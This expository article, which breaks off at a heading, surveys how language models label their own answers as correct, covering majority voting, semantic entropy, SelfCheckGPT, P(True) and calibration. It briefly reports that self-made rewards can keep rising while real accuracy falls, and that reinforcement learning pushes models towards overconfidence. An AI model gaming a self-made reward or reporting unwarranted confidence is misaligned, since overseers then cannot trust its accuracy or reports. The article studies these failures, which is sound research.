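# Correctness labels that a language model makes for itself, and the errors they hide

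## What a self-made correctness label is

A correctness label records whether an answer is right. For example, if a language model gives 381 as the product of 17 and 23, the label is "incorrect", because the product is 391. Developers need many such labels to test and train models. They normally get the labels from ground truth, meaning the real answer or a check that settles the question independently of the model. An answer key supplies ground truth for a school mathematics problem, and a proof checker supplies it for a formal proof.

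A self-label is a correct/incorrect mark that comes from the same model as the answer, without outside evidence such as an annotator's judgement, an answer key or a stronger model. Self-labels are usually made from a batch of rollouts. A rollout is one sampled answer to a question, including the reasoning. Sampling is partly random, so ten rollouts on one question may give ten different answers or the same answer every time. A labelling procedure can mark as correct the answer that most rollouts reach, ask the model to judge an answer, or search for the labels that fit together best across many statements.

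Some similar methods fall outside this definition. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the wording of the first model's answer is. This method needs no answer key either, but the second model provides outside evidence because it may have learned something that the first did not.

### Why developers want labels without annotators

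Careful human labelling is slow. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, uses verdicts from six computer-science graduate students. Three of them independently judged each recorded run and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours, including a second check of the hardest cases.

Simple labels from people cost far less, though still more than a model's. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or about 8 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The labels marked hate speech in other people's text, not the correctness of the model's own output, so the study is evidence only about price.

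Training increases the number of answers that need marking. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a model on 256 problems at a time with 16 rollouts for each, which gives 4,096 answers to mark before each update. Without an answer key, someone would have to solve the 256 problems or mark the 4,096 answers for every update. Training that depends on ground truth is therefore limited to existing labelled data and fields where a program can check the result.

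For other tasks, spending more on human labels would not help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) points to questions on which correctness is ambiguous. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) considers models whose abilities exceed those of their human supervisors, where good human labels are difficult or impossible to get. This is the more ambitious reason for wanting self-labels, but it makes them hard to test, because people who can't judge the answers can't judge the labels either. Researchers mostly test their procedures on tasks that have an answer key, which they hide from the procedure and use only for the final evaluation. They then have to treat success on those tasks as evidence of success on the tasks that motivated the work.

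### What the labels are for

The most direct use of a self-made label is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces rollouts, each rollout gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. With ground truth, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the label-free version that Wilson and colleagues study, a rollout scores 1 if its final answer is the most common among the rollouts for that question. Models can also train directly on their own solutions, with the majority answer in place of the true one. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.14% from doing this with several Qwen2.5 models, slightly less than the same method gained with true answers.

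Self-labels can also be used to train a judge, a model that scores other models' answers (usually called a "reward model"). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* trained such a judge without human labels, then used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Training a judge this way can spread mistakes in the labels, because the judge can repeat them when it scores answers that nobody had labelled.

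A third use is to train confidence estimates, which are numbers for how likely an answer is to be right. Developers can train the model to state the estimate in words, or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal activations. They can also train the model to abstain, which means replying that it does not know where the label is "incorrect". In both cases the system learns from the self-labels what to be unsure about, so a wrong answer labeled "correct" trains it to be confident in that answer.

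Wrong labels are not always harmful. *MILES* (2026) describes a system that builds a memory of useful reasoning steps from rollouts that match the model's own consensus answer. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, training the part that selects memories only on truly correct rollouts did not change accuracy by a statistically detectable amount. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain sound steps that a memory of steps can use. A confidence estimate does not have this benefit, because it concerns only the final answer.

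### A hundred questions

Self-made correctness labels can be mostly right and still fail in a particular place. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times, and a simple procedure marks an answer "correct" if the model gives it nearly every time.

| How the model answers | Questions | Self-label |
|---|---|---|
| Right nearly every time | 55 | correct |
| Unstably, sometimes right and sometimes wrong | 15 | incorrect |
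| Wrong, in scattered ways | 12 | incorrect |
| Wrong, in the same way each time | 18 | correct |

The procedure assigns 73 positive labels, of which 55 are true and 18 false. Its precision, the share of positive labels that are true, is 55/73, or about 75%. This is higher than the model's overall accuracy, which is about 62% if it gets half of the unstable questions right. But all 18 false labels are on repeated errors. The scattered errors, which a second attempt would have exposed anyway, are all labeled correctly.

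Other measures show this more clearly than precision does. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a labelling procedure marks as correct. Excluding the 15 unstable questions, the model gets 30 wrong, and the procedure marks 18 of those answers as correct, a false-positive rate of 60%. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The right answers here are all stable, so each one ranks above the 12 scattered errors and ties with the 18 repeated ones. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 18/2) / 30 = 0.7.

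Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A model that has learned these labels perfectly will state nearly 100% confidence on all 73 stable answers, but it will be right on only 75% of them. This 25-point gap shows up only when its confidence is checked against ground truth, because its confidence matches the self-labels.

The 18 questions are a blind spot, a class of errors that the model makes and its own labelling procedure marks as correct. Gorbett describes the same danger in deployment, where any detector that relies on the model's own uncertainty misses confident errors. A blind spot depends on both the model and the procedure. If asked directly whether one of the 18 answers is right, the model might answer no, and a procedure based on its verdicts would then catch an error that stability missed. Going from ten rollouts to a thousand would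 not help, because it only gives a better estimate of how stable each answer is, and the repeated errors really are stable.

The 75% figure also does not carry over to other questions. On a harder set with 25 stable right answers and the same 18 repeated errors, precision would fall to 58%, and no one could detect the drop from the labels alone.

Self-labels therefore differ from those of a careless annotator who gets the same number wrong, because the annotator's mistakes are scattered and a colleague can catch them. In training, the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of true labels at random, the training update kept its direction, but reversing the same share by a rule common to all questions destroyed that direction. Their result concerns errors that push the update the same way across many questions. Eighteen errors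 that each repeat within one question may have eighteen separate causes or may all come from one misconception, and the self-labels look the same in either case. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong labels of this kind as the main cause of training collapse, in which the self-made reward keeps rising while real accuracy falls.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

The idea of a self-made label is much older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern in noise. With a teacher, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder showed that when the machine learns from its own output instead, it does not converge to that optimum, though in any practical case it performs almost as well. Later work on self-training has repeatedly found both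 the shortfall and the nearly equal performance.

Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, brought self-training to language with an algorithm that tells apart the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "plant" meaning a living thing or a factory. The algorithm starts from a seed word for each sense, such as "life" and "manufacturing", and labels the few sentences that contain one. It then learns which other nearby words go with each sense, uses them to label the remaining sentences, keeps the new labels whose probability passes a threshold, and repeats. Yarowsky reported accuracy above 96% with no hand-labelled training sentences.

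The procedure could also undo some of its mistakes. If the probability of a sentence's label fell below the threshold, the sentence lost the label and returned to the unlabelled pool. Yet Yarowsky noticed that certain strong clues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class", and added two ways to dislodge them: widening the stretch of text around the word, and randomly varying the threshold. This is an early example of a blind spot, because an entrenched clue produces confident labels that keep it in place.

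The name "pseudo-label" comes from Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) treats as the first use of the technique in deep learning for images. A pseudo-label is a model's prediction reused as a training target. For each unlabelled picture, Lee's network takes the class to which it gives the highest probability and trains on it as if it were the truth, alongside a smaller set of pictures with real labels. The quantity that training minimises is

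L = L_real + α(t) · L_pseudo,

where the two terms are the average errors on real labels and on pseudo-labels. The weight α(t) starts at zero and grows as training goes on, so that the network learns something from real labels before it begins to learn from itself. On handwritten digits with only 100 real labels, pseudo-labels cut the test error from 21.89% to 16.15%. With 3,000 real labels the error went from 3.72% to 2.80%.

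Lee also explained why this can work even though the pseudo-labels contain no new facts about the digits. Training on them pushes every prediction towards certainty, which moves the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. If each cluster of pictures belongs to a single class, the boundary should be there. If a cluster lies on the wrong side of the boundary, the same training makes the network more confident in its mistake.

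Researchers later called this hazard "confirmation bias". The term appears in *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017), and Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define it as overfitting to the incorrect pseudo-labels that a network predicts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they measured an error of 11.40% for plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 real labels. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes the network's predictions less confident, reduced the error to 7.16%. With only 500 real labels, the error with blending was still 32.10%, so they also set a minimum number of images with real labels in every training batch.

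That last remedy adds some ground truth, which most of these older methods already had. Yarowsky had seed words, and Lee had digits with real labels. A language model's label for its own answer has, by definition, no ground truth behind it. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still give confirmation bias as the way pseudo-labelling goes wrong, and they recommend feedback from outside the model wherever errors are consequential.

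### Whisper and Swiss German

Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, ran into the problem when training Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe Swiss German dialect as Standard German. The training text came largely from professional broadcast subtitles, which condense and rephrase what people say. In one experiment, on 106 hours from five television series, Akeret replaced a subtitle with Whisper's own transcript wherever the two closely matched, reasoning that the transcript would stay nearer to the speech. Using these transcripts as training targets amounted to labelling them correct.

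The model began with a word error rate (roughly, the share of words it gets wrong) of 27.12%. Training with its own transcripts lowered this to 26.49%, and training on the original subtitles lowered it to 26.54%. The transcripts gave no measurable gain over the subtitles. Akeret's explanation is that the transcripts contain the model's habits, which training then reinforces. The model tends to use the perfect tense ("hat gemacht") where the reference text has the simple past ("machte"), and it also tends to use broadcast vocabulary and editorial phrasing.

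The experiment is small and its results are mixed. The run on Whisper's transcripts also used corrected subtitle timings, and a third run with those timings and the ordinary subtitles reached only 26.96%. The transcripts did half a point better than that, but the starting figure comes from a test of just 200 utterances, too few for half a point to mean much. The subtitles also acted as an outside filter. Transcripts with gross mishearings would rarely have matched a subtitle closely enough to enter the training set, and those that did enter cannot have differed much from the text they replaced. Differences in tense and phrasing could easily pass this filter, and any consistent tendency in Whisper's transcripts would also affect the labels made from them.

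## Labels from agreement among repeated answers

The simplest way to get correctness labels from a language model is to ask it the same question many times and treat the most common answer as the right one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this vote as a way to choose a final answer, and other researchers later used it to make labels. The method assumes that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while faulty attempts go wrong in different places and so tend to end in different answers. If many attempts end in the same wrong answer, the vote can label that answer correct.

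### The procedure

For each question, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample m rollouts.
2. Extract the final answer from each.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Take the answer with the largest group as the majority label.
5. Mark each rollout "correct" if its answer matches the majority label, and "incorrect" if it does not.

One example from Wang, Wei and colleagues is a word problem about a 60-mile bike trip with stops after 20 miles and 15 miles before the end, which puts the stops 25 miles apart. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it generated the most probable word at every step, but sampled rollouts reached 25. Suppose ten rollouts give 25 seven times, 40 twice and 45 once. The majority label is 25, with a vote share of 70%, and the procedure marks seven rollouts correct and three incorrect.

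The result of the vote depends on how answers are extracted and grouped. For arithmetic, Wang, Wei and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is". If a parser picks up the wrong number, the vote is counted for an answer the model didn't give, and if the comparison rule does not recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, it splits one group into two. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule for comparing answers, which limits where voting works.

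The votes could also carry weights, for instance the probability the model assigned to each rollout. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, weighting did not improve PaLM's accuracy. A plain majority vote was right on 74.4% of the problems, compared with 74.1% with weights adjusted for rollout length and 59.9% with unadjusted weights. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for every rollout, so they hardly changed the vote.

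More rollouts make the vote more stable but take more compute. Wang, Wei and colleagues used 40, though they found that 5 or 10 gave most of the benefit. *TTRL* (2025), an early method for training on majority labels, samples 64 rollouts for the vote and keeps 32 of them for training. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that consistency checks often take 5 to 10 times as much compute as a single answer. Its method makes sampling up to three times faster by reusing the computation for opening words that several rollouts share.

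Temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, also affects the vote. Published settings mostly lie between 0.5 and 1. At a temperature of zero, all the rollouts would be practically identical, and the vote share would be 100% on every question, whether the answer was right or wrong. A vote share is therefore meaningful only relative to the temperature used. Voting also requires some variety among the rollouts. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the model UL2-20B reached a majority accuracy of 21.2% with ten rollouts from a search for the most probable texts, and 25.3% with ten randomly sampled rollouts.

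The last choice is whether to label every question or only those where the top answer wins a minimum share of the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a rule of the second kind, which assigns a positive label only when the votes concentrate on one answer and the runner-up is well behind. Another variation, which He and colleagues include in their survey, is to ask the question again in different words. A rollout earns one point for matching the majority on the original wording and another for matching the majority on the new wording. This should expose answers that depend on the question's wording, but probably not those that come from a misconception about the subject.

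### Right marks from a wrong label

When the majority label is wrong, some of the marks based on it can still be right. Suppose the right answer is 15, and ten rollouts give 12 three times, 15 twice, and five other wrong answers once each. The majority label is 12, so the three rollouts that gave 12 are wrongly marked correct and the two that gave 15 are wrongly marked incorrect. The other five are rightly marked incorrect. In general, when the label is wrong, the share of marks that are right equals the share of rollouts that match neither the label nor the right answer.

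*TR-ICRL* (2026) gives such marks to the model as feedback while it works on a question. In tests on competition mathematics, the majority label was right only 16.56% of the time on AIME 2024, yet 71.71% of the marks were right. On AIME 2025 the figures were 20.00% and 73.33%. The paper calls this "lucky reward".

These figures overstate how well the marks work as correctness labels. When the majority label is wrong, every "correct" mark on that question is false, and so is the "incorrect" mark on any rollout that found the right answer. The only accurate marks on that question are the "incorrect" ones given to wrong answers that differ from the majority. Those marks can still be useful in reinforcement learning, where penalizing a bad answer also provides a training signal, but anyone who wants to know which answers to trust needs the "correct" marks to be accurate.

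### Answers in free text

Exact matching fails when answers are sentences, because it would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true. A language model judges entailment using the question as well as the answers, since "Paris" on its own doesn't state a claim.

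The next step measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters. In the simpler version of the method, the probability P(C) of a cluster is the fraction of sampled answers that fall into it, and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(C) · ln P(C),

summed over all clusters. (The full version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers, and performs about the same.) If all ten answers have one meaning, SE is 0. If they split 7, 2 and 1 over three clusters, it is about 0.80, and ten different meanings give ln 10, about 2.30.

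Semantic entropy gives one score to a question, whereas the majority vote labels each rollout. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the majority vote would label all ten rollouts correctly. The semantic entropy would be 0.67, and a strict threshold would reject all ten answers, including the six right ones. A developer may want that caution when deciding whether a system should decline to answer.

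Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and arithmetic word problems, sampling ten answers per question at temperature 1. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. Although the method uses no ground-truth labels, it also did better than a classifier trained on such labels to predict errors from the model's internal activations, which averaged 0.687.

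The clustering can itself cause errors. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The entailment judge put the two answers in separate clusters because the year does not entail the day, so the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception or reasons badly in a systematic way. Farquhar repeated the point in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method misses these errors because their semantic entropy is 0.

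Their test counted all wrong answers, including consistent ones, and they take the good result as a sign that confabulations are a main category of error. But the test's design favours that conclusion. Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, and the researchers withheld these to make the questions harder and induce confabulation. A model that has to guess will guess differently each time, so arbitrary errors could make up a smaller share of errors in ordinary use.

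### Long passages and translations

Because a long answer can mix right and wrong sentences, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence separately. It samples 20 more answers to the same prompt and asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. A "no" counts as 1 and a "yes" as 0, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score. A variant that needs less compute makes the comparison with a small model trained to detect contradictions. The variant that needs the least compute only looks for words that rarely occur in the other samples, and *SelfCheck-Eval* later extended it by counting words of similar meaning together.

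Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies and similar articles. People then checked all 1,908 sentences and found that only 27% were accurate. The researchers scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. For picking out the accurate sentences, random guessing scores 27, the same as the percentage that were accurate, and the best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 67. Using more samples improved the results, with diminishing returns.

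They also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which is outside evidence. This raised the score for identifying accurate sentences only from 67 to 73, so agreement among the samples worked almost as well as the article on that task. The gap was larger on the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, where the score rose from 53 to 65.

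Most of these methods use a second model to compare the answers. Semantic entropy uses GPT-3.5, and SelfCheckGPT gets its best scores with ChatGPT. The second model judges only whether two texts agree, not whether either is true, so it adds much less outside evidence than one that judges the answer itself. It also isn't essential, since with four samples per answer, the correlation with human scores for whole passages was 76 when ChatGPT compared GPT-3's answers and 73 when GPT-3 compared its own.

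Translations and summaries have no single correct answer on which rollouts could agree. For these tasks, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, replace matching with similarity. A small embedding model turns each of 64 rollouts into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The procedure keeps only the largest cluster of vectors and gives each rollout in it a score,

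S(a) = (1/n) · Σ sim(a, b),

where n is the size of the cluster, b runs over the other rollouts in it, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The rollout with the highest score becomes the preferred answer in training and the one with the lowest score the rejected answer. The result is a ranking, which says that one translation is better than another and not that either is correct.

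Training on these pairs improved scores for nearly every combination of model and task, though often only slightly. In German-to-English translation, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 17.6 to 20.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 20.2 to 20.8. Training on the model's own grades for its answers was less stable, and in one case cut BLEU from 16.1 to 3.5. Rewarding high-probability outputs also failed badly in some cases, but on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model it beat semantic voting on most measures.

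A high score in this system means that a translation is typical of the model. One of the paper's examples is the German phrase "im Boden versinken", literally "to sink into the ground", which people use when they are mortified. Several rollouts use the literal translation. Wishing the ground would swallow you up is more natural in English, but a rollout with that wording could score lower because it is unusual.

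### Two ways for a majority label to be wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error in a majority label. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the most common answer in the sample may happen to differ from it. They work out the case of questions with only two possible answers.

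Let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is right. The most probable answer is the one that would win if the model produced unlimited rollouts, and it is right when ρ is above 1/2. Let B be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the majority of m rollouts misses it. The probability U that the majority label is wrong follows from two cases:

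- If B = 0, the label is wrong exactly when the sample misses the most probable answer, so U = V.
- If B = 1, the label is wrong unless the sample misses the most probable answer, so U = 1 − V.

A single formula covers both:

U = B + (1 − 2B) · V.

V shrinks quickly as m grows. For the majority to miss the most probable answer, the fraction of right rollouts in the sample has to land on the other side of 1/2 from ρ, and so has to differ from ρ by at least |ρ − 1/2|. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, limits the probability of such a deviation:

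V ≤ exp(−2m · |ρ − 1/2|²).

B does not depend on m, so more rollouts remove the sampling error but leave B unchanged. The table gives the label's exact accuracy for two questions, one where each rollout is right with probability 0.6 and one where that probability is 0.4.

| Rollouts (m) | Label accuracy, ρ = 0.6 | Label accuracy, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
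| 31 | 0.872 | 0.128 |

For m = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the figure is the probability of three, four or five right rollouts: 10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683. Each figure in the second column is one minus the corresponding figure in the first. On the question where the model is usually wrong, a single rollout gives the right label 40% of the time, but a vote of 31 does so only 13% of the time, because the label is right only through sampling noise, which the extra rollouts reduce.

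The bound is loose for small samples. At m = 31 it limits V to 0.54, while the true value is 0.13. It is more useful for showing how the number of rollouts needed grows as ρ approaches 1/2. Guaranteeing that V is at most 5% takes 150 rollouts at ρ = 0.6, 600 at ρ = 0.55 and almost 15,000 at ρ = 0.51.

As the number of rollouts grows, the error rate of the labels across a set of questions approaches the fraction of questions on which the most probable answer is wrong. For example, with 70 questions at ρ = 0.6 and 30 at ρ = 0.4, the expected label accuracy is 54% with one rollout, 57% with five and 65% with 31, and it never exceeds 70%. More rollouts raise the average accuracy even though they make the labels on the 30 questions with ρ = 0.4 less accurate.

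Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer generally cannot identify the first kind of error without outside evidence. Their derivation assumes that rollouts are independent, which is true of the sampling, since the model draws each one afresh. But all the rollouts come from the same weights, so they can repeat the same errors, and a vote among 31 of them is weaker evidence than a vote among 31 people.

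### When there are many possible answers

Most questions allow more than two answers, and this helps the vote. The right answer then needs only more votes than any other single answer, not more than half. The improvements that Wang, Wei and colleagues measured on GSM8K, with 40 rollouts per question, show how much difference this makes:

| Model | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of the majority label |
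|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

LaMDA was right far less than half the time, yet voting raised its accuracy by more than ten points. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no answers, LaMDA started much higher, at 65.4%, but voting added only 2.4 points. We would expect this from the two-answer analysis. A model that scores 65% can still lean the wrong way on many questions, and with two options all its wrong votes go to the same answer.

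Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, show that with many answers the number of rollouts depends mainly on the margin between the top two. If those have probabilities p₁ and p₂, their method for deciding when to stop sampling needs roughly

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε)

rollouts to be sure of the winner, except with probability ε. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.30 and fourteen wrong ones have 0.05 each. With ε = 0.1, about 26 rollouts are enough, even though 70% of them will be wrong. With two leading answers at 0.40 and 0.30, the number is about 322.

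The "certificate" in this work guarantees only that the winner is the model's most probable answer, which may be false. A wrong answer can win with a modest share of the votes if the model reaches it by one common misreading and the other rollouts scatter. In such a case, a vote that misses the top answer is less likely to help than it was with two answers, since it may settle on a different wrong one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting because it discards minority answers even where the majority reflects a systematic bias.

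### Vote share and difficulty

Majority labels are more often right when the majority is large. Wang, Wei and colleagues found on GSM8K that the share of rollouts that give the winning answer correlates strongly with accuracy, and suggested using this share to estimate the model's uncertainty. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the relation on DAPO-MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, with 64 rollouts per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base. For both models, accuracy rises with the number of rollouts that give the winning answer and drops sharply when that number is small.

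They also plotted how often at least one of the 64 rollouts was right, which was far more often than the majority was. On many problems, then, the model found the right answer but the majority gave a different one, so the procedure marked the successful rollouts "incorrect". Yu and colleagues respond by also giving weight to minority answers and by penalising all rollouts when the majority is too small.

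Vote shares vary widely even within one test. Wang, Wang and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts from a small Qwen mathematics model for each of 83 problems from the AMC, an American school competition, and the votes ranged from nearly unanimous to highly fragmented. They treat the vote share as a measure of stability, meaning how likely the same label is to win again in a new sample, and state that it does not determine whether the label is correct. This is compatible with the correlation that the other two groups found, since the models' most consistent answers were mostly right in those tests but need not be on other questions.

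Difficulty lowers both agreement and accuracy. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan measured the top answer's lead over the runner-up, relative to its sampling noise, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. The lead was smaller and more variable on harder problems, so a developer without an answer key can use it to estimate roughly which problems are hard for a model. The labels are also much less accurate on harder problems. PaLM's majority label was right on about three quarters of grade-school problems, whereas the one in *TR-ICRL* was right on about a sixth of the problems from AIME 2024. When Wang, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct label its own answers to AIME 2025, almost none of the labels were right.

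## Labels from asking the model to judge its answer

A vote needs many rollouts and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. A developer can avoid both by showing the model a single answer and asking whether it is right. The reply, or verdict, can be yes, no or a probability. This method also works for long explanations and computer programs, where no two rollouts would match. The model can also reject an answer that it gives every time, which is impossible with a vote.

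### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard form of the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt contains a question, a proposed answer the model wrote earlier, and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the method can score the answer without having the model write a reply. The score, called P(True), is the probability of option A, and an answer that scores above 0.5 counts as correct.

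"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested four Anthropic models, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, grade-school maths, story completion and Python programming. When the prompt contained only the question and the answer, P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct, was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples improved the calibration but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. The examples include the correct verdicts, so this version uses some ground truth, and strictly speaking only the version without examples produces self-labels.

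Bigger models were better at judging their own answers in almost all the tests. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this to suggest that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The verdicts also improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own samples before asking about one of them. In one example, the question is who the third US president was. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". The lists helped more with short answers than with maths solutions and programs. They show the model some of the evidence that a vote would use, so they probably help least when all five samples contain the same error.

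Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. A model's own answers may be borderline between valid and invalid, since it would rarely produce an answer that it rates as clearly wrong.

The prompt is still in use, but the 2022 figures are now mostly of historical interest. The models tested then had only been trained to predict text, while current assistants are trained further, which changes the probabilities that P(True) is based on.

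### Scores from token probabilities

The cheapest score needs no second question. The model has already computed a probability for each token while writing the answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

c(y|x) = Π π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where x is the question, y_t is the answer's t-th token, and π is the model's probability for that token given everything before it. The product shrinks with length. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, while twenty give 0.12. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes most of this effect.

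A related score uses the entropy at each step, H = −Σ p · ln p, summed over all possible next tokens. H is 0.33 if the model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens, and 0.69 if it splits it evenly. The average of H over the answer measures the model's uncertainty about the next token as it wrote.

Both scores mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model that might produce either answer gives each a lower probability, even if it gives almost none to any other president.

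This problem mostly disappears when the answer must come from a fixed list. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all permitted options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, this raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC from 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.788.

They treat verdicts in the same way. After the model has answered, they ask "Is this answer correct?" and compute

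ĉ = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" has 0.1, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The model has to generate only one extra token. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, dividing by the sum of the two probabilities raised Gemma's AUROC from 0.520 to 0.775, but it made almost no difference for another model, GLM-4-9B.

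### How later training changes the verdict

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers of a certain kind are right, and that the model gives each of them the same probability p of "Yes". Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning teach a model to reproduce example texts. If the examples contain correct verdicts, this training minimises

−0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one maximises

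0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. It therefore pushes the verdict towards certainty, although 30% of the answers are wrong. Xie and colleagues make this argument in a more general form. They extend it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

They sorted Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA by confidence into ten equal groups. In the six most confident groups, average confidence was 1.000 to three decimal places, while accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%.

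Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem with an early assistant model, and largely solved it by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a probability of 99% becomes 86%. The adjustment can improve the confidence estimates, but it keeps the answers in the same order and doesn't change any label set at a threshold of 0.5, because a probability of 50% stays at 50%.

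Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same seven tasks. The table gives averages over the tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
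| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gave the best verdicts. The table does not show that reinforcement learning damages them, although Xie and colleagues describe the result that way. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and another round slightly lowered its ECE, which they attribute to the gain in accuracy. Only DPO reduced the AUROC. A better test would compare a model before and after its first round of reinforcement learning. All three kinds of training used answer keys, so the improvement came from ground truth rather than self-labels.

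### Threshold, wording and language

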